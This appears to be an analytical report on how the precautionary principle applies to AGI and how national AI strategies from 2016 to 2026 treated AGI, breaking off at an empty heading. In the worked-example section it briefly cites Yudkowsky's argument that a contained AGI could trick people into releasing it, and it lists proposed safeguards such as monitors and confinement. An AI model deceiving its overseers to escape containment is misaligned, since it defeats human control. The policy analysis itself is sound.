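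Almost everyone agrees that human extinction is unacceptable, but people disagree about whether excluding AGI research from a national strategy would prevent it. In Steel's summary of Gardiner's rule, the precaution must assure that the catastrophe will not happen. A worldwide halt might come close to meeting that requirement, but one country's decision not to fund AGI research does not if other countries continue theirs.

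The condition about gains causes the most trouble. Sunstein objects that it confines the rule to trivial cases, since real precautions usually cost a lot. Gardiner replies that a large sum of money can still be a small sacrifice. He thinks people might care little about a two-year delay in accumulating luxury goods, however much the delay cost, if it avoided a climate catastrophe and guaranteed everyone a decent life. But the gains that supporters expect from AGI are not luxuries, since they include treatments for people who are ill now and an escape from poverty.

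Defenders of exclusion can answer that a temporary halt only delays these gains, and that narrower AI may supply some of them. That would reassure a healthy thirty-year-old more than someone with a terminal illness, who might not live to benefit. They can also adopt Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, on which some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. Extinction is the obvious candidate. But a government that refused to accept even a tiny chance of extinction, whatever the benefit, would have to give up much besides AGI, possibly including its nuclear weapons.

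Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends taking it, so the case is little help in judging precautions that are expensive or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

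### A worked example

The table below uses invented payoffs for a government choosing between three policies. The government does not know whether AGI is controllable, and its advisers guess there is a 1% chance that it is not. "Largest regret" is the most a policy's payoff could fall short of the best policy's payoff in the same circumstances.

| Policy | If AGI is controllable | If AGI is not controllable | Expected value at 1% | Worst case | Largest regret |
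|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted research | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Research under strict conditions | 60 | −10 | 59.3 | −10 | 40 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For unrestricted research, this is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, the highest of the three options. Under maximin, the government chooses exclusion, because a worst case of 0 is better than −10 or −1,000. It gives up a very likely gain of 60 to avoid an unlikely loss of 10.

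Gardiner's restricted rule does not apply here. The condition about probabilities holds, because the advisers' 1% is only a guess. But two others fail, because research under strict conditions has a tolerable worst case and a government that values the gain of 60 cares more than a little about gains. The rule therefore does not support exclusion, and the government has to decide on other grounds. Some writers on precaution prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Under that rule, the government would choose research under strict conditions.

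Small changes in the numbers can change these answers. Once the chance that AGI is uncontrollable rises above about 4%, research under strict conditions has the highest expected value. At 10%, the figure in Kelly and Martin's survey, unrestricted research has an expected value of −10, worse than exclusion.

The −10 matters as much as the probability because it rests on the assumption that strict conditions would contain an uncontrollable AGI. Kelly and Martin report an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AGI development, that an AGI in a secure laboratory could trick people into letting it out. If he is right, the worst case for research under strict conditions is also −1,000. Under Gardiner's rule, a government that cared little for the gains should then choose exclusion. But if other countries would build an uncontrollable AGI anyway, the worst case for exclusion is −1,000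 too, and maximin ranks the three policies equally.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's own version of the principle starts from Rio's idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. He adds that the remedy must be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

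Steel's consistency requirement excludes the rule "if an activity could possibly lead to human extinction, ban it". The rule supports a ban on AGI research, but it also counts against that ban, because the ban could possibly lead to extinction too, for instance by leaving humanity without the means to stop an engineered pandemic.

An advocate of a ban could make the knowledge condition stricter, so that the rule applies only where there is some scientific evidence of a route to extinction. A ban then satisfies the rule if there is evidence that AGI could lead to extinction and none that doing without it could. Winter and Bullock would dispute that, since they think a wealthier society with more intelligence available may be better at averting catastrophes. This still improves on Sunstein's deadlock, because the two sides now disagree about evidence.

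Efficiency then means choosing the least burdensome measure that reaches the chosen level of safety. A government should not ban the research if secure laboratories and outside testing would reach that level, but if they would not, it is irrelevant that they are less burdensome than a ban. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of containment could accept all of Steel's requirements and still conclude that only a ban is enough.

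The encyclopedia also describes the work of economist Alan Randall, who adds that a good remedy both protects people and produces more evidence about the threat. Safety research and monitoring could do both for AGI. A ban on building more capable systems would still allow researchers to study existing ones, but a strategy that excluded all AGI research, including research on its risks, would preserve the uncertainty that had justified the exclusion.

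### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival rule in 2004. Under it, the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and people who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof. They must count the benefits a restriction would block as well as the harms it would prevent, and judge both by science instead of popular fears. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

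A government could follow More's principle and still restrict AGI research if the evidence of danger was strong. But the principle gives known and proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. That is sensible for most technologies, whose early accidents are small enough to learn from, but risky when the first serious accident could be irreversible, because the threat might remain hypothetical until it was too late to act.

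Winter and Bullock similarly presume that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run. They call this a rough heuristic and do not think it justifies leaving everything to the market, since even strong believers in free markets would not let private individuals buy nuclear weapons.

### Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an extreme case for developing technology quickly. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, assumes that an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and use their energy to support worthwhile lives. If so, every year of delay in developing the technology wastes some of that energy.

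Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, the stars could then support about 10³⁸ simulated lives at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay loses some 10²⁹ potential lives. Bostrom also gives a more conservative estimate, which assumes ten billion people with biological bodies per star. On that estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

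Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. By existential catastrophe he means the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic reduction of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future would last one billion, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same share humanity gains in expectation when its chance of survival rises by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore values a one-point reduction in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. Later writers have absorbed this point so fully that, according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they often use his title phrase for the loss of the future itself rather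 than the loss from delay.

By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to AGI research would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The arithmetic does not show that a halt would lower the risk. If a halt moved the work to more reckless developers and raised the risk by the same amount, Bostrom's reasoning would count just as strongly against it. His reasoning also does not support giving up AGI permanently. Under his definition, that would itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity could never reach its potential without AGI.

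Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. He considers an alternative, "person-affecting" view, on which obligations are mainly to people who are alive now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would shorten about six billion lives by an average of 40 years, which is terrible but comparable with other great human tragedies such as poverty and disease. If there is even a small chance that advanced technology could greatly extend life, people alive today also have an enormous stake in it arriving before they die. A government that took this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction, and might reasonably want to develop the technology faster. Economists have since quantified that trade-off.

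Unlike Gardiner, Bostrom uses only ordinary expected value and does not need a precautionary principle. A government that rejects the principle as irrational may therefore still have to put safety before speed if it cares enough about the distant future.

### The principle in AI policy since 2025

Wallsten and colleagues define the precautionary principle as making rules to avoid possible harms "even without evidence on the likelihood of those harms occurring". They think this might suit an extremely risk-averse population but can stifle useful innovation. Although they object to such rules, they want the US government to study catastrophic scenarios carefully, and they support both federal and university AI research.

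Their submission casts some doubt on Sunstein's claim that no reasonable person could object to the weak version. A government that waited for evidence of how likely existential threats were before regulating them would be using uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. Rio forbids this unless the government can show that the available measures are not cost-effective.

They also cite the European Union's AI Act as a largely precautionary law, because it generally requires developers to prove that their systems are safe. Winter and Bullock describe the EU's version of the principle differently, as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the costs of regulating and of failing to regulate. This version, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes, is close to what Wallsten and colleagues recommend in place of the precautionary principle, so part of the transatlantic disagreement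 is about terminology. Winter and Bullock most strongly criticize a "hard" version, under which nobody may do anything risky without first proving it safe. They argue that it would prohibit transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) for the foreseeable future.

Kelly and Martin make the legal case for applying the principle to AGI. They cite the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change as evidence that the principle is now fundamental to international environmental and climate law. As they word it, a risk of enormous harm requires "the necessary action" even when its probability is uncertain. This version sets a higher threshold of harm than Wingspread and requires more than Rio, which asks only for cost-effective measures. They call the principle "surely applicable" to AGI but give no legal argument for extending it beyond the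 environment, so their case is stronger as an analogy than as a statement of existing law. They propose a narrow treaty on the conditions in which developers build the most advanced models, with duties to report and submit to verification. It would not affect other AI development.

David Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws on evolutionary biology to reach the principle. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven and that even an AGI with the right goals might be dangerous. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it uses lineages that happened to survive, as he acknowledges, and because an AGI would not be a biological species.

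He then argues that the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof without prohibiting anything, so people who want to build AGI must show that its risks are manageable. The wording he calls the principle's "strongest formulation" is essentially Rio's, which does not include the burden of proof; that part comes from Wingspread. He does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

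Klotz also asks funding agencies to explain why general intelligence is valuable before they pay for work on it. A ministry could do that in a few pages, but showing that the risks are manageable would take years of safety research, some of which the ministry would probably have to fund itself.

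## 2016 to 2022: how the first national AI strategies treated AGI

The first national AI strategies rarely mentioned the precautionary principle. The forecast that mattered most to the officials writing them was that AGI was decades away. Some took this as a reason to leave AGI out of current policy, and others as a reason to start funding research early. Both conclusions appeared in the United States in the same month.

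### Two American documents, October 2016

The Obama administration set out its general position on AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council defined AGI as a "notional future AI system" at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It saw a "broad chasm" between AGI and the narrow AI of the day, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

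The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

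The council also wanted the government to watch for AGI. Researchers at its workshops suggested three kinds of warning sign:

- a single system that handles broad, loosely structured work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does;
- a single method that replaces several of the separate methods AI then relied on;
- a solution to a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one area to another.

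President Obama gave a similar reason for watching for AGI in an interview with *Wired*. He said that, "as a precaution", there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He was treating precaution as a reason to pay attention to AGI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, quotes the interview.

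The second document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. It listed "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among the subjects for long-term investment and described the goal as systems with "the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence". The plan said the field might be entering a "third wave" of AI that could explain itself and work across many domains.

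The plan also had a passage on long-term safety, which considered software that might one day rewrite itself without human programmers. It called for research on four safeguards:

- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods for a system to infer what its users value;
- values that self-modification provably cannot change.

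This list covered most of what AI safety researchers were then working on. But the plan gave no agency a budget or an agenda, so it allowed this research but did not ensure that any would be done.

Both documents relied on the same forecast but drew opposite lessons from it. In its original wording, which a later edition reprints, the strategic plan said that most researchers thought general AI was "still decades away" and that reaching it would take a long, sustained research effort. Research planners have good reason to fund work that takes 30 years, even though regulators have little reason to write rules for a machine that nobody can build yet.

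The planners wanted federal money to go to long-term research with no clear profit, because companies were unlikely to fund it. That was sensible as a general rule but badly wrong about AGI, which became one of the most heavily funded private research goals in history.

### The same plan in 2019 and 2023

The Trump administration released an updated plan on 21 June 2019 (Wright 2019, *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*). The National Science and Technology Council's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) kept the text of the original seven strategies, including the "decades away" sentence and the four safeguards, and added new material in shaded boxes. In one box, the plan called for the government to keep funding fundamental research to "strive toward the long-term goal of general-purpose AI". In another, it acknowledged that solutions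 to many safety and security problems "remain elusive" and called for methods of containing AI that would keep up with its capabilities. The new wording maintained the previous administration's commitment to general AI and, if anything, slightly strengthened it.

The Biden administration asked for public comments on the next revision in February 2022. Without using the term AGI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) warned that increasingly general-purpose systems could raise the prospect of catastrophic harm and asked for safety research that looked ahead to more capable AI. More than 60 people and organisations commented, and most discussed the social effects of AI or its safety and security.

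The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) appeared in May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Its passage on general-purpose AI dropped the "decades away" sentence and instead discussed foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It described GPT-4 and similar systems as having "skills that might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". The term "general-purpose AI", which in 2016 had meant a distant machine with human versatility, now also covered products that people could already buy.

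The safety section named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" as a long-term risk that needed more research. No earlier edition had stated this risk so plainly. However, the section dropped the 2016 plan's list of four safeguards, so a researcher looking for ideas would have found the 2016 plan more useful.

### The National Security Commission on AI, 2021

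Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence authorisation act for 2019. The commission, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, approved its final report in March 2021 after two years of work. Its best-known recommendations concerned money, skilled people and competition with China. It wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). VentureBeat reported that the commission also asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and called the sum a "modest down payment".

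AGI was not among these headline recommendations. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came closest to addressing it in the overview chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, which lists "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" as one of five research frontiers for the coming decade. The commissioners were also more careful about forecasting than the White House had been, noting that few people five years earlier, in 2016, would have predicted AI systems able to write text almost indistinguishable from a person's.

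*AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024), published by a successor group to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, reports that many of the group's team had tracked AGI since their early days at the commission. In a January 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the group urged the US president to organise "moonshot" programmes, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to win a competition with China over AGI. Given that memo, the commission's relative silence on AGI in 2021 is hard to read as indifference.

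### China, 2017

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. The plan does not contain the term AGI, as the Millennium Project noted, but in it the Council told researchers to start early on directions that might change the paradigm of AI, including advanced machine learning and computing modelled on the brain. The Council also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

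Some Chinese officials did fund AGI research under the plan. In 2020 the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which had government support. The national leadership first named general AI as an aim in 2023.

Foreign readers tended to see China's 2017 plan as a declaration of a race. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 meeting on AGI and the great powers, warned against picturing China as a single closed entity with one AI drive, since many agencies and companies with different agendas were involved. It recommended starting early with cooperation on low-stakes matters, so that the habits and institutions would exist when the stakes were higher. The meeting's participants came mostly from AI safety groups, universities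 and companies, and none listed a government employer.

### The European expert group, 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. Their ethics guidelines, though not a strategy, show more open disagreement about AGI than any of the national documents. The December 2018 draft ended a list of "critical concerns" with potential longer-term ones. Its examples included artificial consciousness and an AGI that improves itself without supervision, which it placed in the "very distant future". The draft described the probability as very low and the potential harm as very high, and recommended keeping such risks under review. It also said that the group had not agreed on how far the listed items were real concerns, and asked the public for help.

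The final version of April 2019 kept the item on longer-term concerns but moved AGI into a footnote. The footnote states that some people see AGI and superintelligence as examples of such concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". The main text refers to "black swans", rare events with enormous effects that nobody sees coming, and calls for regular assessments because the stakes are high and developments are uncertain.

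The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, gave his account of the wider dispute in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including AI that people can no longer understand or control. He said that members from industry and others who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". Metzinger was involved in the dispute, but the published texts are consistent with his account, since the final guidelines list concerns where he had wanted prohibitions.

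Of these documents, the guidelines come closest to the reasoning of the Rio Declaration. But the regular assessment of AGI that the experts asked for would have cost little and would not have stopped anyone from building it.

### Russia, 2019

President Putin approved Russia's AI strategy by decree in October 2019, after the state-controlled bank Sberbank had led the drafting. The strategy uses the term "universal (strong)" artificial intelligence, which it defines as able to solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt as a person does. This meaning is close to AGI because it concerns the range of things a machine can do. Philosophers usually mean something else by "strong AI", a term John Searle introduced in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

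Russia's strategy defines "promising methods" of AI partly by their use in developing strong AI, and it supports research on such methods. It also warns that developing strong AI could have negative as well as positive consequences. Russia was therefore one of the first countries to make AGI a research goal in a national strategy. But it had far less computing power and private investment than the United States or China, and strong AI was a small part of a document that was mostly about data, training and commercial use.

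### The United Kingdom, 2021

Britain's National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan from September 2021, was the first from a major government to commit explicitly to taking a specific AGI risk seriously: "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AGI whose goals conflict with people's. The government said it also took seriously the unforeseeable changes that such an AGI would bring. The strategy acknowledged that AGI might sound like science fiction but noted that the concern was not confined to the fringes of the field.

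Several modest commitments followed. The Office for AI, a small government unit, was to coordinate assessments of long-term safety. The government also promised to track AI progress more closely and to work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue". The strategy did not create a laboratory for testing advanced models, and Britain built one two years later. It also did not restrict capability research, which continued in London at DeepMind, one of the companies trying hardest to build AGI.

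### Where the documents fall

| Document | What it did about AGI | Nearest treatment |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Kept distant fears out of current policy; recommended monitoring and some research | Exclusion as infeasible, for the time being |
| NITRD plan, 2016, and its 2019 update | Listed general AI and long-term safety as research subjects | Adoption as an aim, without its own budget |
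| Executive Office of the President, 2023 | Kept the aim and named existential risk | Adoption as an aim, with study of the risks |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Listed more general AI as a research frontier | Silence in the headline recommendations |
| China's plan, 2017 | Did not use the term; funded related basic research | Silence |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Asked for regular assessments | Study of the risks |
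| Russia's strategy, 2019 | Supported methods aimed at "strong" AI | Adoption as an aim, on a small scale |
| UK strategy, 2021 | Promised to assess and monitor the risk | Study of the risks |

None of these documents excludes AGI research as dangerous. The "study" entries don't limit research to risks, since neither the British government nor the European experts proposed withholding money from capability research. "Adoption" in 2016 meant a few paragraphs in a research plan, not a national project with its own computers.

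### Who was building AGI

Governments could have learned how many projects were trying to build AGI from *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, a 2017 paper by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It was the first survey of its kind. Baum used published papers, websites and earlier lists to find active AGI projects. For each one he recorded the type of institution, the countries involved, any military connections, the size, the stated goals, whether it published its code, and whether it worked on safety.

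He found 45 projects with participants in 30 countries. Most belonged to companies or universities, and most were small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. Most projects were in the United States, and almost all were in the United States or allied countries. The exceptions, in China and Russia, all had strong academic or Western ties. Most of the 45 projects were not visibly active on safety.

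Few projects had identifiable military connections. Some of those that did were American university groups with grants from military research agencies. Such grants are common in US computer science and do not imply a weapons programme. Civilian state money was at least as important. The European Union was the main funder of the Human Brain Project, which Baum counted among the world's three largest AGI projects, at a time when the Commission's experts were arguing over whether AGI was realistic.

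The Human Brain Project also shows how much the count depends on the definition. A stricter survey would have left out the project, whose leaders mainly wanted to advance neuroscience and medicine. The method would also miss any secret project, which is a serious gap when studying military involvement.

McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The rise from 45 exaggerates the growth, because the second survey included projects the first had missed. Military ties were still uncommon. Neither survey measured how close any project was to succeeding, and a one-person project counted the same as DeepMind. Still, they were good evidence that private companies would be central to AGI research.

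### Why governments left AGI out

The comments the White House received in 2016 explain the reasoning more fully than the strategies do. MIRI published extracts from some of the 161 responses. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported that most experts thought superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". He also worried that exaggerated beliefs about AI would lead to disappointment and then a backlash against research, as had happened in Britain after the Lighthill report. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American society of AI researchers, asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat", but also called for public funding for safety engineering.

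Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued instead that officials should avoid language suggesting that the risk of a runaway AI was known rather than "entirely speculative", because nobody could quantify it. His argument would still apply if AGI were close.

The extract from Manuel Beltran of Boeing came closest to a precautionary case for excluding AGI. He wrote that nobody should impede narrow AI, whose benefits were obvious, but that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But he asked only for long-term work on the ethics of pursuing AGI. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values, so that people could deal with the problem early instead of reacting to a disaster.

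Governments that left AGI out of their strategies from 2016 to 2022 mostly did so because they thought it was far away or did not think about it at all. Precaution had almost nothing to do with AGI's low standing, so people who argue against excluding AGI as a precaution cannot cite these strategies as examples of that mistake.

### Was "decades away" a good reason?

The covering letter's forecast that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036, was more confident than the White House's own evidence justified. The National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Someone who holds that view can hardly think AGI "very unlikely" four years earlier. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away, which suggests that experts were very uncertain and had not reached a consensus.

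The council defended its scepticism by citing the history of over-optimism in AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, but it took 40. The warning is fair, and some of Lighthill's correspondents were also wrong to expect general AI in the 1980s. But the council reported in the same document that experts had been surprised by how fast AI was improving. On a well-known image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. Forecasters had evidently been too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, but the council drew a lesson only from the over-optimism.

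Even a correct forecast would not have shown that governments could wait, because research is slow. The NITRD planners observed that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, took more than 30 years to get from its foundations to useful technology. If making AGI safe took as long, a government expecting AGI in 30 years would have needed to start immediately. The planners' decision to list long-term safety as a research subject straight away holds up much better than the council's advice that distant fears should hardly affect policy.

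The council's other argument, that the right policies were almost the same either way, was reasonable in 2016. There were no models that could help someone plan a biological attack, so a government had nothing to test for, and work on ordinary security and reliability was useful under any forecast. The argument weakens as AGI gets closer. A government that expects AGI within a few years might want to inspect training runs, license developers or negotiate a treaty, and it would want none of these if it thought AGI was a fantasy. The institutions needed to do these things take years to build, so a government that waits until the policies diverge will have lost time.

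### How the forecast has done

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined answer gave a 50% chance by about 2061, and in 2022 the date was almost the same, 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

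These dates are less certain than they look. Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and their combined answer was 2116. Experts whose estimates differ by almost 70 years depending on the wording do not have a reliable model of when AGI will arrive. A government relying on "decades away" should have been as worried by this as one relying on "next year".

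The warning signs from the White House workshops have been a better guide than the dates. Transfer learning stopped being a grand challenge once large language models could apply a single round of training to translation, programming and law. The separate methods of 2016 have also largely given way to one family of neural networks that handles text, images and sound. Both changes were plain by the 2023 update, which described foundation models in much these terms. Robots, however, still lag well behind people at housework. Two of the three signs had therefore appeared within about seven years, although the council had expected AGI to take decades.

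As of December 2026, the letter's forecast that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years looks wrong. OpenAI's president has announced the AGI era, and many forecasters now give timelines of a few years or less. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a sceptic can still maintain that it has not arrived, and the forecast period runs until October 2036. But a government could no longer responsibly base its policy on AGI being very unlikely by then.

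## April 2023 to mid-2026: governments that made AGI an aim

In late April 2023, a few weeks before the White House dropped "decades away" from its research plan, China's leaders endorsed general AI. The Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, included one sentence about it in its summary of a quarterly economic meeting. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide translates the sentence as an instruction to attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence", build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. According to Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post*, no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned AGI.

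### China

The Chinese term in that sentence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, which by 2023 included chatbots. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the party's economic policy, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". People associate those qualities with AGI, but the newspaper didn't specify how much of each a system needs to qualify.

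City officials in Beijing turned the sentence into policy within weeks. In an official English text, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 measures to promote AGI, most of which address what companies need to train large language models, such as computing power, training data and software. It proposes modest uses, such as guiding patients to medical services, answering questions about government policy and supporting bank customers, all of which developers could attempt with the models of 2023. Only the eleventh measure describes AGI research in a stricter sense, covering basic theory, autonomous agents, AI with a physical body and AI modelled on the brain.

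Heide reports that the officials described the need for compute as "urgent" and planned to have Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre pool and subsidise it. They also called for more research on aligning AI with people's intentions and for independent non-profit bodies to design tests for models. Developers of models that could sway public opinion at scale would have to submit them to a security assessment. Beijing was therefore promoting capability research under conditions, but the firmest one protected the party's control of opinion and had little to do with preventing catastrophe.

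The Chinese state also backed two institutes with different ideas about how to reach AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city, pursued scale. Its Wu Dao 2.0 model of June 2021 had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Song-Chun Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) favours systems that learn many tasks from little data, as children do. In January 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a simulated small child that chooses its own tasks in a virtual home. By backing both, China avoided the mistake of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had put most of its money into logic programming. So far scale has worked much better, though mostly in private companies.

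Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the first since 2018. The official account, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), emphasises self-reliance and practical applications, and Xi also called for new laws and risk monitoring. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, has similar priorities. Its clause on general AI comes at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies, and commits the state only to "exploring" paths towards it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes the clause as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but also as a sign that officials doubt whether scaling up current models is the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina,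 2026) also finds the wording cautious, with no near-term timetable.

It may not even have been the first reference. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant points out that the same Chinese phrase has appeared in national AI plans since 2017, and argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. That may be why the Millennium Project did not find "AGI" in the 2017 plan. Commentators have mostly overlooked a second line in the new plan, which includes building a brain-inspired general intelligence system in a list of brain-science projects. This is a more definite goal than exploring paths.

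By 2026, China had a national AGI aim, but it took up two lines in a plan that gave far more space to chips, robots and the use of AI in industry. These documents do not describe a crash programme, though a secret one would not appear in them.

### The United States

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, approved the report. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before all others.

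The commissioners defined AGI both as a system "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as one that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. These are different standards, so a programme manager could not have told from the definition when the project was finished. By mid-2026 Congress had not created the programme.

The Trump administration treated AI as a race but did not make AGI the goal. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance, which thezvi, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, calls "Full Racing Mindset". But AEI, a Washington think tank, found the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. Research under the plan could still help someone build AGI, because the plan prioritizes "new and transformative paradigms that advance the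 capabilities of AI". It also prioritizes interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and evaluation, and directs the intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier projects.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories so that AI models can help design experiments and machines can run them. Priorities include fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The project could succeed without anyone building AGI. In the title of *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), "super intelligence" is the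 executive branch's new name for all AI.

Congress put AGI into law through the defence authorisation act. *S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Mike Rounds, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The version that passed as Section 1535 renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. They must consider how commanders could override an advanced system.

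The committee has powerful members, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. They found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may have been meeting without publicity.

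### South Korea, Japan, Britain and the European Union

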